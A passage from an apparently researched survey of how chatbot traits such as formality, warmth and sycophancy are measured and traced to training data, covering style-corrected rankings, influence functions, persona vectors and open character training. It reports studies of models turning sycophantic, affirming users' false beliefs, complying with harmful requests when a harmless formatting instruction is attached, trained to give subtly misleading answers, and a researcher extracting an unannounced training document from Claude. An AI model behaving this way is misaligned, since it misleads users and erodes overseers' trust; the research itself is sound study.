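The statistical remedy is to add style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × ℓ + δ × f)

Here ℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, and f is the difference in formatting, such as the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The coefficients γ and δ measure how much voters reward length and formatting, and s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models after accounting for style. A single regression on all the votes estimates the coefficients and strengths together.

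Suppose model A beats model B in 62% of votes, a score gap of about 0.49. A's answers are typically one unit longer and one unit more formatted, and votes on all models together give γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. Style accounts for 0.4 of the gap. Without that advantage, A's lead would be about 0.09, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%.

The regression can separate length from quality only because the length difference varies from pair to pair. If every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, votes couldn't show whether people preferred a model for its quality or its length. The correction can also remove credit for useful content. An answer that covers prolonged use of two medicines is longer than one that doesn't, and a voter who prefers it for that reason is rewarding content. Features left out of the formula, such as warmth or a confident tone, still count towards a model's strength.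 The correction also doesn't help voters check whether the dose in an answer is right.

### Approval and correctness

Readers infer a chatbot's ability from its manner. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), participants read a conversation with either an agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot. On a scale where 0 is neutral, they rated the agreeable chatbot's intelligence at 0.47 on average and the other's at 0.25. The ratings measure only impressions, since the study did not test what either chatbot could do.

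To find out whether training made a model more helpful or only more convincing, researchers need to measure how much people approve of its answers and check the same answers against an independent answer key that the raters must not see. The table gives an invented example with 100 answers from a model before and after preference training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
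| Correct answers that raters approve | 45 | 48 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 15 | 30 |
| Total approved | 60 | 78 |

Approval rises by 18 points, so a developer who looked only at approval would report a large improvement, but the model is right no more often than before. The most informative figure is the share of wrong answers that raters accept, which doubles from 30% to 60%. Raters could realistically be misled this way, because the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors when answers sounded assertive. Raters also need about as much time and access to sources as real users have. With more, the test would show what careful checkers accept, and most users don't check carefully.

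### The model's confidence and the reader's

Perceived and actual calibration also need to be measured separately. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the model's own confidence with its accuracy, but readers see only the wording of its answers. A researcher can ask readers how likely they think each answer is to be right, then calculate ECE from their estimates.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the other half, and is right exactly that often. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But if it doesn't say how sure it is of each answer, readers may assume every answer is 85% likely to be correct. The model's average accuracy is 70%, so readers overestimate it by 15 points, and they can't tell the reliable half from the unreliable half.

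Now the model adds "I'm not sure" to the answers in the unreliable half, and readers lower their confidence in those answers to 50%. Their error is 5 points on the reliable half and zero on the other, or 2.5 points on average. The model's underlying answers and probabilities haven't changed, and its own ECE is still zero. Readers' error fell only because the wording now conveys the uncertainty already in the model's probabilities.

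The effect on real readers could be smaller or larger, but they seem to need the explicit warning. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people relied on plain statements about as often as on openly confident ones. A calibration evaluation that measures only token probabilities or stated percentages therefore misses most of what reaches the user.

### What "professional" leaves unmeasured

Researchers have mainly measured professionalism by tone, formality and structure, and how much of each people prefer depends on the task. In the LMArena votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, structured formatting had a strength of 0.22 for résumés but only 0.03 for professional emails. Voters slightly disliked personal pronouns in those emails (−0.10) and slightly liked them in song lyrics (0.07). A single formality score averaged over all prompts would hide such differences, and a model could score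 well on average by being equally formal with everyone.

People also expect professionals to be candid and to know the limits of their knowledge, as Anthropic asks of Claude. A formal, well-organised and courteous answer that recommends a dangerous drug dose would still score highly on measures of tone.

Counting disclaimers is a poor way to measure whether a model knows its limits, because a model can attach a disclaimer to everything, including what it knows well. When Dunlap and colleagues matched their system's findings to the human list, they paired "GPT includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the human observation that ChatGPT refuses questions outside its knowledge. To measure whether a model knows its limits, a researcher has to vary what it can know, as Han and colleagues' honesty questions do by asking about invented things. A good professional asked about a drug that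 doesn't exist says so, or at least admits to never having heard of it.

### Checks on a trait measure

An AI judge may prefer an answer because it came first, so researchers should show it each pair in both orders. *VibeCheck* counts a pair as equal for any judge whose verdict depends on the order. *EigenBench* does so only when the judge reverses its choice, and keeps the verdict if the judge picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Both rules remove false differences, but they also push the measured trait towards zero when reversals are common. A study should therefore report how often its judges' verdicts changed with the order.

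Length needs a separate test, because a longer answer has more room to show almost any trait. The simplest test is to repeat the comparison on pairs of similar length. If the model that seemed more candid in 60% of all pairs seems so in only 51% of these, the judge was mostly measuring length. Rewriting answers to change one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence if the rewriting changes nothing else.

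Using several judges guards against any single judge's biases, especially if the judges come from different developers. Running one judge with several versions of its instructions, as Findeis and colleagues' toolkit allows, shows only whether the wording affects the verdicts. Judges that agree can still be wrong, since two models that both favor confident prose can both rate the more confident answer as more accurate when it isn't.

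People should label a sample for each trait, so that the judge model's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with one another. Chang and colleagues found that models differed from people on kindness about as much as people differed among themselves. That is reassuring for a subjective trait, but a judge can easily meet this standard when people disagree a lot. For accuracy, the judge's labels should be compared with an answer key.

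A result should also hold on prompts that weren't used to build the measure. Chang and colleagues describe their kindness scores as relatively consistent across three sets of prompts, but some models changed rank between sets. Of five models, Grok 4 ranked fourth on questions from Reddit and second on prompts that volunteers had written for an assistant, while GPT-4.1 fell from third to last. *Side Effects of Character Training* used only moral dilemmas and acknowledges that these may not bring out traits such as a poetic or mathematical manner. To test how an assistant expresses doubt, the new prompts must include questions it can answer, questions it can't, and some on which it is close to guessing.

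## How a trait is traced to the data or training step that caused it

Measuring a trait in a finished model does not show what caused it. To find the cause, a researcher has to work out how strong the trait would be if certain preference pairs, a certain reward or a whole training stage had been absent. For a set of pairs,

effect of the pairs = trait after training on all the data − trait after training without them

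Retraining a model without a suspected dataset or training step directly measures how much the trait changes, but each suspected cause needs its own training run. Methods that use less compute predict the change from the data or the model's internal states, so developers need to retrain only to test the most likely causes.

Even retraining can mislead when a trait has two causes. If the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs both teach a formal tone, removing either one may leave the model almost as formal as before. A developer who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither causes the formality.

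### Comparing stages and retraining

Developers often save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. Giving every checkpoint the same prompts shows at which stage a trait appeared. Studies that did this found that OLMo 3 gave in to objections more often after DPO. This method narrows the search to a stage, but it doesn't identify which preference pairs in that stage caused the trait.

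Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, went further with OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same developer. They chose it because the OLMo models were the only recent, competitive open models released with the data and checkpoints needed for retraining. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.6% of answers to 120 such prompts, while the pre-DPO checkpoint almost never did.

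OLMo 2's DPO data contained about 378,000 pairs of answers. Twenty language models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri used the model's internal states to rank all the pairs by how closely they matched the change in behaviour. They then either removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. For comparison, they did the same with 30,000 random pairs.

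| Change to the data | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 pairs removed | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 30,000 labels swapped | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, far more than removing random pairs did, which is strong evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped to cause it. Swapping their labels cut it by 78%, but swapping the labels of random pairs also cut it by about a third. Some of the 78% may therefore come from wrong labels weakening whatever DPO teaches. Accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 72.5% to about 68% after either kind of swap, but did not fall when pairs were removed.

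The random runs also show roughly how much the results vary between training runs. The rate was 8.2% after removing 12,000 random pairs and 6.7% after removing 30,000. A developer who retrained once and saw a change of one percentage point could not be confident that the removed pairs had caused it.

Some of the 20 language models wrote a far larger share of the top-ranked answers than of the data as a whole. With the best ranking method, dropping all pairs from four such models lowered the rate by 85%, to 1.2%. This fits the OLMo 3 result, in which the policy picked up sycophancy from the model that wrote the preferred answers.

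Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to test only one behaviour because each test required a full DPO run. Their comparison of checkpoints also showed that DPO had taught the model to put section titles in bold and to give longer replies to short greetings, but they did not test which preference pairs caused these changes. In the closest such test, Movva and colleagues relabelled LMArena votes, which changed a reward model's scores but did not involve a policy.

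### Comparing the data with what the model learned

A method that takes less compute compares how the trained model's answers differ from the original model's with how the chosen answers in the preference data differ from the rejected ones. If the preference data made the model more formal, the chosen answers should tend to be more formal than the rejected ones.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, made this comparison as part of a study of which preference pairs teach a model most effectively. DCRM stands for distance-calibrated reward margin, a score for each pair:

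DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability gap + 1)

A pair of answers has a high DCRM if one is clearly better although the two are much alike. The score combines three measures. The reward gap is how much higher a reward model scores the chosen answer. Edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and the probability gap is the difference between the log-probabilities the starting model gives them. Datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to produce larger gains (a correlation of 0.59) on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

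To see what models had learned, one study used GPT-4o-mini to pick the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs from a list of about 30 features, such as correctness, humour and "casual or formal". It then did the same for 200 pairs that each contained a trained model's answer and the original model's answer to the same new prompt. For a Llama 2 model trained on its own answers, the KL divergence between the two sets' feature distributions was 0.21 for features that training was meant to improve, such as helpfulness, and 0.13 for features of manner and style. Both figures are fairly low, so features that often differed in the training data also tended to differ after training.

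A divergence of 0.13 still allows sizeable changes. If two features each made up half of the differences in the data, but 75% and 25% after training, the divergence would be 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the direction of calculation. It would also help to know the divergence for data the model had not trained on, since GPT-4o-mini may often name tone or helpfulness when comparing any two answers.

The figure for manner has a more basic limitation because GPT-4o-mini recorded only that answers differed on features such as "casual or formal", not which answer was more formal. The distributions could therefore match even if chosen answers were more formal than rejected ones and the trained model became more casual.

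In another experiment, Huang and Goyal did track whether tokens became more or less common. They trained a Llama 2 model on pairs in which Gemma 2 wrote all the chosen answers and Mistral wrote all the rejected ones, and they counted the tokens in the model's answers before and after training. Symbols for bold type and bullet points became more common after training, and they were also more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. The researchers report the same for emojis, but the emoji token they cite from the data is the code for a line break, so there is better evidence that the model learned its formatting from the data than that it learned to use emojis from it.

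In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied training in rounds, where a model writes new answers, receives preferences between them and trains on those preferences. With existing methods, the features of the models' answers moved further from those in the original preference data with each round. A developer who inspects only the original human choices would miss whatever the later rounds added.

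### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this old statistical tool to reward models. They first collected a small validation set of pairs with the preference they wanted, such as pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one. The influence of a training pair d on the loss over that set is

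I(d) = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_d

- **g_d** is the gradient of the pair's own loss. Training on the pair pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
- **H** is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from one pair into an estimate of how far the parameters would move.
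- **g_val** is the gradient of the validation loss, which shows how that movement would affect the validation set.

A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss, so the pair moves the model away from the preference the researcher wants.

Take a reward model with a single parameter w, the number of points it adds to the longer answer in a pair. If longer answers win half of 15,000 training pairs, the best value of w is 0, and there H is 0.25. For a pair in which the longer answer won, g_d is −0.5. For a validation set in which the shorter answer always wins, g_val is 0.5. So

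I(d) = −0.5 × (1 / 0.25) × (−0.5) = 1

Dropping the pair removes its 1/15,000 share of the training loss, so the validation loss should fall by about 1/15,000. One pair has little effect, but ranking every pair by its influence can identify a large group that shift the validation loss in the same direction.

Real reward models have too many parameters to compute H⁻¹ exactly. Min and colleagues used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and they compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They warn that the approximation's error may grow with model size.

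One test of influence scores used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with 6.6% of the labels flipped to favour longer answers. A flipped pair had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time. With 4.2% of the labels flipped to favour sycophantic answers, the figure was 71%. Simpler statistical methods reached 53% to 62%. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores caught more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did.

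A developer would still have to check many unflipped pairs. By the researchers' figures, catching 80% of the labels flipped to favour longer responses also flagged about a third of the other pairs, so only about one in seven flagged pairs had a flipped label. The highest-ranked pairs are more useful to check. In the original HH-RLHF data, with no labels flipped, people judged 47 of the 100 highest-ranked pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

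Min and colleagues also flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the validation pairs with concise answers rose by up to 14%. This was a lenient test because they had used the same validation pairs to choose which labels to flip. They did not train a policy with the corrected reward model.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 pairs were enough to detect the bias, but using a set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the figure for length from 80% to 62%. To investigate formality, a developer would need pairs from a similar source in which the less formal answer wins and both answers are about the same length.

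### Directions in the model's internal states

Influence scores can favour training examples that merely share wording with the validation answers. Researchers can avoid this by looking for the trait inside the model. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's internal states that correspond to traits. To extract one for formality, a researcher has the model answer the same questions with instructions to be formal and with instructions to be casual, then subtracts the average internal state for the casual answers from the average for the formal ones. Fein and colleagues used the same subtraction with direct and hedged answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the process can be automated using only a description of the trait.

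The vector can help to flag training data before any training takes place. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the formula as

projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

A persona vector can be used to compare the model's internal state for a training answer with its internal state for its own answer to the same prompt. If the training answer measures 5 along the formality direction and the model's own answer measures 4.8, the difference is only 0.2, so imitating the training answer would teach the model little formality, however formal that answer is. Xiao and Aranguri report that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between the projections of training data onto persona vectors and the changes in behaviour after fine-tuning.

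Preference pairs need a different subtraction, because DPO pushes the model towards one answer and away from another. Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the internal state for the rejected answer from the state for the chosen one, which gave each pair a direction. To get a direction for the change in behaviour, they used the old checkpoint's internal states, subtracting the state for its own answer from the state for the new checkpoint's answer. They ranked the pairs by how closely their directions aligned with the change in behaviour, then removed or relabelled the highest-ranked pairs.

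Adding the direction to the internal states of the checkpoint from before DPO raised harmful compliance from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction, but barely changed it on prompts without one. This shows that the direction can produce the behaviour. The evidence that the preference pairs caused it comes only from the retraining.

Kowal and colleagues combined trait directions with influence functions. Their method estimates how each training example affects the strength of a trait direction, whereas an ordinary influence function estimates the example's effect on the loss for particular answers. They tested it on four fine-tuning datasets that made models more malicious in general. Half of the examples in each dataset were flawed, for instance because they gave bad medical advice. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait, and their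 method performed best among those compared.

They also proved that the projection difference roughly approximates their method. It was much faster, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,170. Leaving out the model's own answer reduced this to 57 seconds, and the fast methods matched ordinary influence functions in many settings. However, it is easier to find bad examples that make up half of the data than a slight preference for formality spread across thousands of ordinary pairs.

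A plain AI judge can sometimes do as well. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, harmful compliance fell to 3.5% using a judge that looked for toxic answers and to 5.1% using their own method. Their method did better at 30,000 pairs and cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the judge. A judge may be good enough for formality, since it can easily recognise that trait. A direction for formality will also partly represent length if the model writes longer answers when told to be formal.

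### How OpenAI traced a verbal habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company diagnosed why its commercial models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The best early clue was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

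The system prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also contained many of these words, and OpenAI thinks reusing its models' answers helped spread them.

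OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still had the habit even though OpenAI never offered the personality with that model. OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only the reward or only the fine-tuning examples removed, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Diagnosing a model that has become more formal

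Suppose users complain that an assistant has become too formal. An AI judge rates 40% of the old version's answers as formal and 62% of the new version's answers to the same prompts. The developer can test the change in system prompt first because this takes no training. With the old system prompt, the new model gives formal answers 58% of the time, so the new prompt accounts for 4 points of the 22-point increase.

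The developer then compares the saved checkpoints of both versions, using the old system prompt throughout. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Checkpoint | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 46% |
| After preference training | 40% | 58% |

An eight-point increase was present before preference training began, so the fine-tuning data are the likely source. Perhaps a more formal language model wrote the new example answers. To check, the developer can keep the same questions, replace the answers with ones in the old style and repeat the fine-tuning. If the new answers were responsible, the figure should fall from 46% to about 38%.

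Preference training added 12 points to the new version but only 2 to the old one. The 10-point difference may have arisen because raters liked formality, or because they liked longer answers that happened to be formal. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this ambiguity as a general problem in learning from choices.

In the new preference data, the more formal answer wins 56% of the time. It is also the longer answer in 80% of pairs. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time whatever its tone, the formal answer should win

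0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Length alone could therefore explain the whole preference. The developer can check this by comparing only pairs of about equal length. If the formal answer wins about half of them, raters probably don't prefer formality itself. If it still wins 56%, raters probably prefer formality or something else that tends to accompany it, such as accuracy.

Retraining is a firmer test of whether length was responsible for the formality. The developer removes some of the pairs in which the longer answer won, until long and short answers win equally often, and repeats preference training. If length was responsible, formality should drop from 58% to about 48%. The developer also does a second run with the same number of random pairs removed, where formality should stay near 58%. If it falls there too, the smaller dataset may be the cause.

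If balancing the lengths makes little difference, the developer can balance tone by removing pairs of equally long answers in which the formal one was preferred. If the model still becomes more formal, the next possible causes to check are the language models that wrote the preferred answers and the reward model's base model, which can pass on its own preferences.

The developer could also ask raters for their reasons when collecting new data. Wojtowicz and colleagues had people choose between options in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, people saw what a model would infer about their preferences and could correct the inference. These corrections could improve the model's predictions of later choices. The experiments did not cover the tone of chatbot answers, and raters may not know that an answer's length swayed them.

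The invented figures add up exactly (4 + 8 + 10 = 22) because the causes do not affect one another, but in practice they might. For example, a prompt that asks for a professional tone could add 10 points to a casual model but only 4 to one that is already formal. The developer can check for this by also testing the old model with the new system prompt.

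## Training chosen character traits with generated rankings

Raters who prefer confident answers can make a model overconfident even if nobody wanted that. In character training, a developer chooses the traits the model should have and writes them down. Language models then generate the training answers and often rank them too.

### Writing the traits down

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 and described it in *Claude’s Character* (2024). It wrote a list of traits in the first person. One of them commits Claude to telling the truth even when people want to hear something else. The training had four steps:

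1. Claude wrote messages that a user might send and that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values.
2. With the traits in view, Claude wrote several answers to each message.
3. Claude ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits.
4. Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train Claude.

No human raters took part, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour. Those checks matter because the model ranks its own answers. If it misinterpreted "open-minded", its answers would reflect that mistake and it would still rank them highly.

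Anthropic chose some traits to keep Claude from being overconfident or underconfident on questions of value. It decided against training Claude to deny having opinions, because models pick up leanings in training and a denial would make Claude seem more objective than it is.

Accounts of Anthropic's method differ. The newsletter Big Technology describes people writing both the messages and the answers that show the desired traits, though this may refer to a different period or part of the training. In late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Lambert recounts that Anthropic then confirmed it had used the document in supervised training. The company now treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on Claude's character and says it plays a crucial role in training.

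OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but not how it trains them to behave that way. According to Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products*, much of character training consists of controlling the language in the training data, for instance by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". He adds that little had been published on character training as of mid-2026. Outsiders can't see how much effort a company puts into making a model follow its published document.

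### An open version of the method

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training, with code, data and trained models. They took three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and trained each to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, loving, sycophantic and deliberately malicious ones.

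For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. The researchers revised the wording after testing early versions of the models.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acted as the teacher. It answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student, the model being trained, answered the same prompts without the constitution. The teacher's answers were always labeled as preferred and the student's as rejected, so nobody compared them. Some prompts came from a general collection, and others were written to bring out a particular statement in the constitution.

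The researchers then trained the student with DPO, using a coefficient of 0.1. They added a loss term that rewards the student for making the preferred answers more likely. This should also counteract DPO's tendency to make both answers in a pair less likely.

With this design, the student may also learn habits of the teacher that are unrelated to the constitution, just as OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy from the model that wrote its preferred answers. A student trained on the teacher's answers without any constitution would be a useful control, but the main experiments don't include one.

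In the next stage, which the researchers call introspection, the student wrote its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The nonchalant version of Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts to teach the student details of the character that the constitution had left out.

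### Making the model choose a trait

Self-reports are a poor guide to behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues tested which traits each model chose to act out. The system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted.

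From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players. The chance that a model picks trait A over trait B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means the model picks A 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

Before training, Qwen tended to choose a methodical and formal manner, Llama more often chose a colloquial one, and Gemma was especially excitable and enthusiastic. The rank correlation between the models' trait scores averaged 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it averaged 0.87, so the three models had come to favor much the same traits. But all three learned from the same teacher model, so some of this agreement may reflect the teacher's tendencies instead of the constitution.

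The test also distinguished similar personas. Both the loving persona and the "flourishing" one, which puts the good of humanity first, moved away from traits such as arrogance. The flourishing persona leaned more towards ethics and less towards sycophancy, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative.

Maiya and colleagues note that opposing traits lost points even though the constitutions list only desired ones, and they take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. But Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall for others to rise. The fact that the opposites of the desired traits fell most is better evidence.

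### Staying in character and keeping abilities

The researchers tested whether a trained model keeps its persona when a conversation starts out of character. The original model wrote the first answer, the user asked for more, and the trained model replied. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas the reply came from. It was scored by F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when every prediction is correct.

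| Model | F1 after DPO only | F1 after DPO and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The difference between the columns shows the effect of the introspection stage, not of character training as a whole. Reflection itself may not have caused the gain. The stage also gave the models more training in character, including practice in long conversations, and either could explain it. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount and source of this data to find out.

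They also ran standard ability tests on three of the personas. MMLU covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
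| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the malicious persona had a notable loss of ability, perhaps by design, since its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. They overlook Qwen's TruthfulQA scores, which fell by about 7 points for both well-meaning personas, about four times the standard error of the difference. The same two versions of Qwen gained more than 10 points on a test of common-sense reasoning, so the training may have changed how Qwen handles test questions as well as how truthful it is.

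Every model in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for commercial assistants. GLM 4.5 Air also both wrote the preferred answers and judged the trait choices. If it applied the word "gentle" in an odd way, the student models would learn that usage and the judge would still count the result as gentle. The researchers acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend human raters and judges from other model families.

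### Traits that shift together

Training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* scored each of the 11 versions of Qwen that Maiya and colleagues released on all 11 traits. It used EigenBench, in which models judge one another, and measured changes from the original Qwen in Elo points. A gain of 120 points doubles a model's share of the judges' trust.

Training raised the intended trait by 156 points on average. Sycophancy rose most, by 241 points. "Goodness", which appears to be another name for the flourishing persona, rose least, by 15 points, probably because Qwen had already been trained to be helpful and harmless and had little room to improve. Training on each of the other ten personas, even the loving one, lowered goodness.

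The most surprising result was that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the malicious constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be malicious. The malicious model gained 52 points on sarcasm. The persona selection model would explain this if sarcasm in human writing often comes from contemptuous characters, but the study did not test that explanation.

The judges may also have mistaken mockery for ill intent, since they read answers to moral dilemmas, where a sarcastic reply can look callous. The judges included the trained personas themselves. Nearly all of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

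Saved checkpoints of the loving model show that much of the gain in lovingness came during DPO, which also lowered goodness. A developer who tracked only lovingness would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in goodness.

### Warmth, errors and sycophancy

Companies often train language models to be warm. In its post on the *persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether this kind of training affects accuracy. The figures below come from the revised version, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

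The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the new replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The study therefore shows the effect of imitating warm answers, not the effect of raters rewarding them.

The warm models made more errors on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average for plain questions, 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

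The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) includes an example in which a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945 and added that they thought he had. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm model replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Their scores on general knowledge and school mathematics were mostly unchanged, although the small Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which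 suggests that fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset with almost ten times as many conversations and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not used, in which models were trained on the original replies with no change of tone. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this neutral training did about as much damage as warm training, or more. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% after neutral training but was 41% after warm training. Shi and colleagues blame the damage on the mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short test questions.

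Their study included versions of the four accuracy and honesty tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Across the three models, the warm version scored higher than the neutral one in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one.

These results weaken the case against warmth in small models but don't settle the question. For common falsehoods and medicine, Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues scored written answers, where a warm manner has more room to soften a correction. The sycophancy test could also barely detect any harm from warmth, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time.

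Shi and colleagues don't explain why cold training left the larger models' accuracy intact. Concise answers may be more accurate, which could have made up for damage from the fine-tuning. Giving the larger models neutral training and testing them with written answers and sad users would help show whether this explanation is right.

In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for empathy, and its factual recall and honesty declined. But making a model warmer may not always make it more compliant. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a form of fine-tuning that made models warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge.

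### Prompting and steering on the same tests

A developer can also ask for a trait in the system prompt, or steer the model by adding a persona vector v to its internal state h at every token:

new h = h + α × v

The number α sets how strong the trait is. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so both are easy to undo.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether prompted, steered and trained models would stay in character when told to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Prompted models often returned to the standard assistant manner. Steering worked much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average.

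GLM 4.5 Air also judged which answers were more coherent. It chose the trained model's answers over the steered model's in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Some steered answers were so exaggerated that they became incoherent. It chose the trained model's answers over the prompted model's 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is close to chance.

A trait that is hard to change can be a drawback. A professional assistant should become more relaxed when a user asks, and this is easier if its professionalism comes from a prompt rather than deep training.

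*Side Effects of Character Training* reports that when the original Qwen was prompted with each constitution, humour and sarcasm came through strongly, but the mathematical trait fell by 26 points, whereas training raised it by 223. Prompting also had different side effects from training. Prompted sarcasm did not raise the malice score, because the judges saw it as an obvious performance, and a malicious prompt raised Qwen's goodness score because Qwen refused to follow it.

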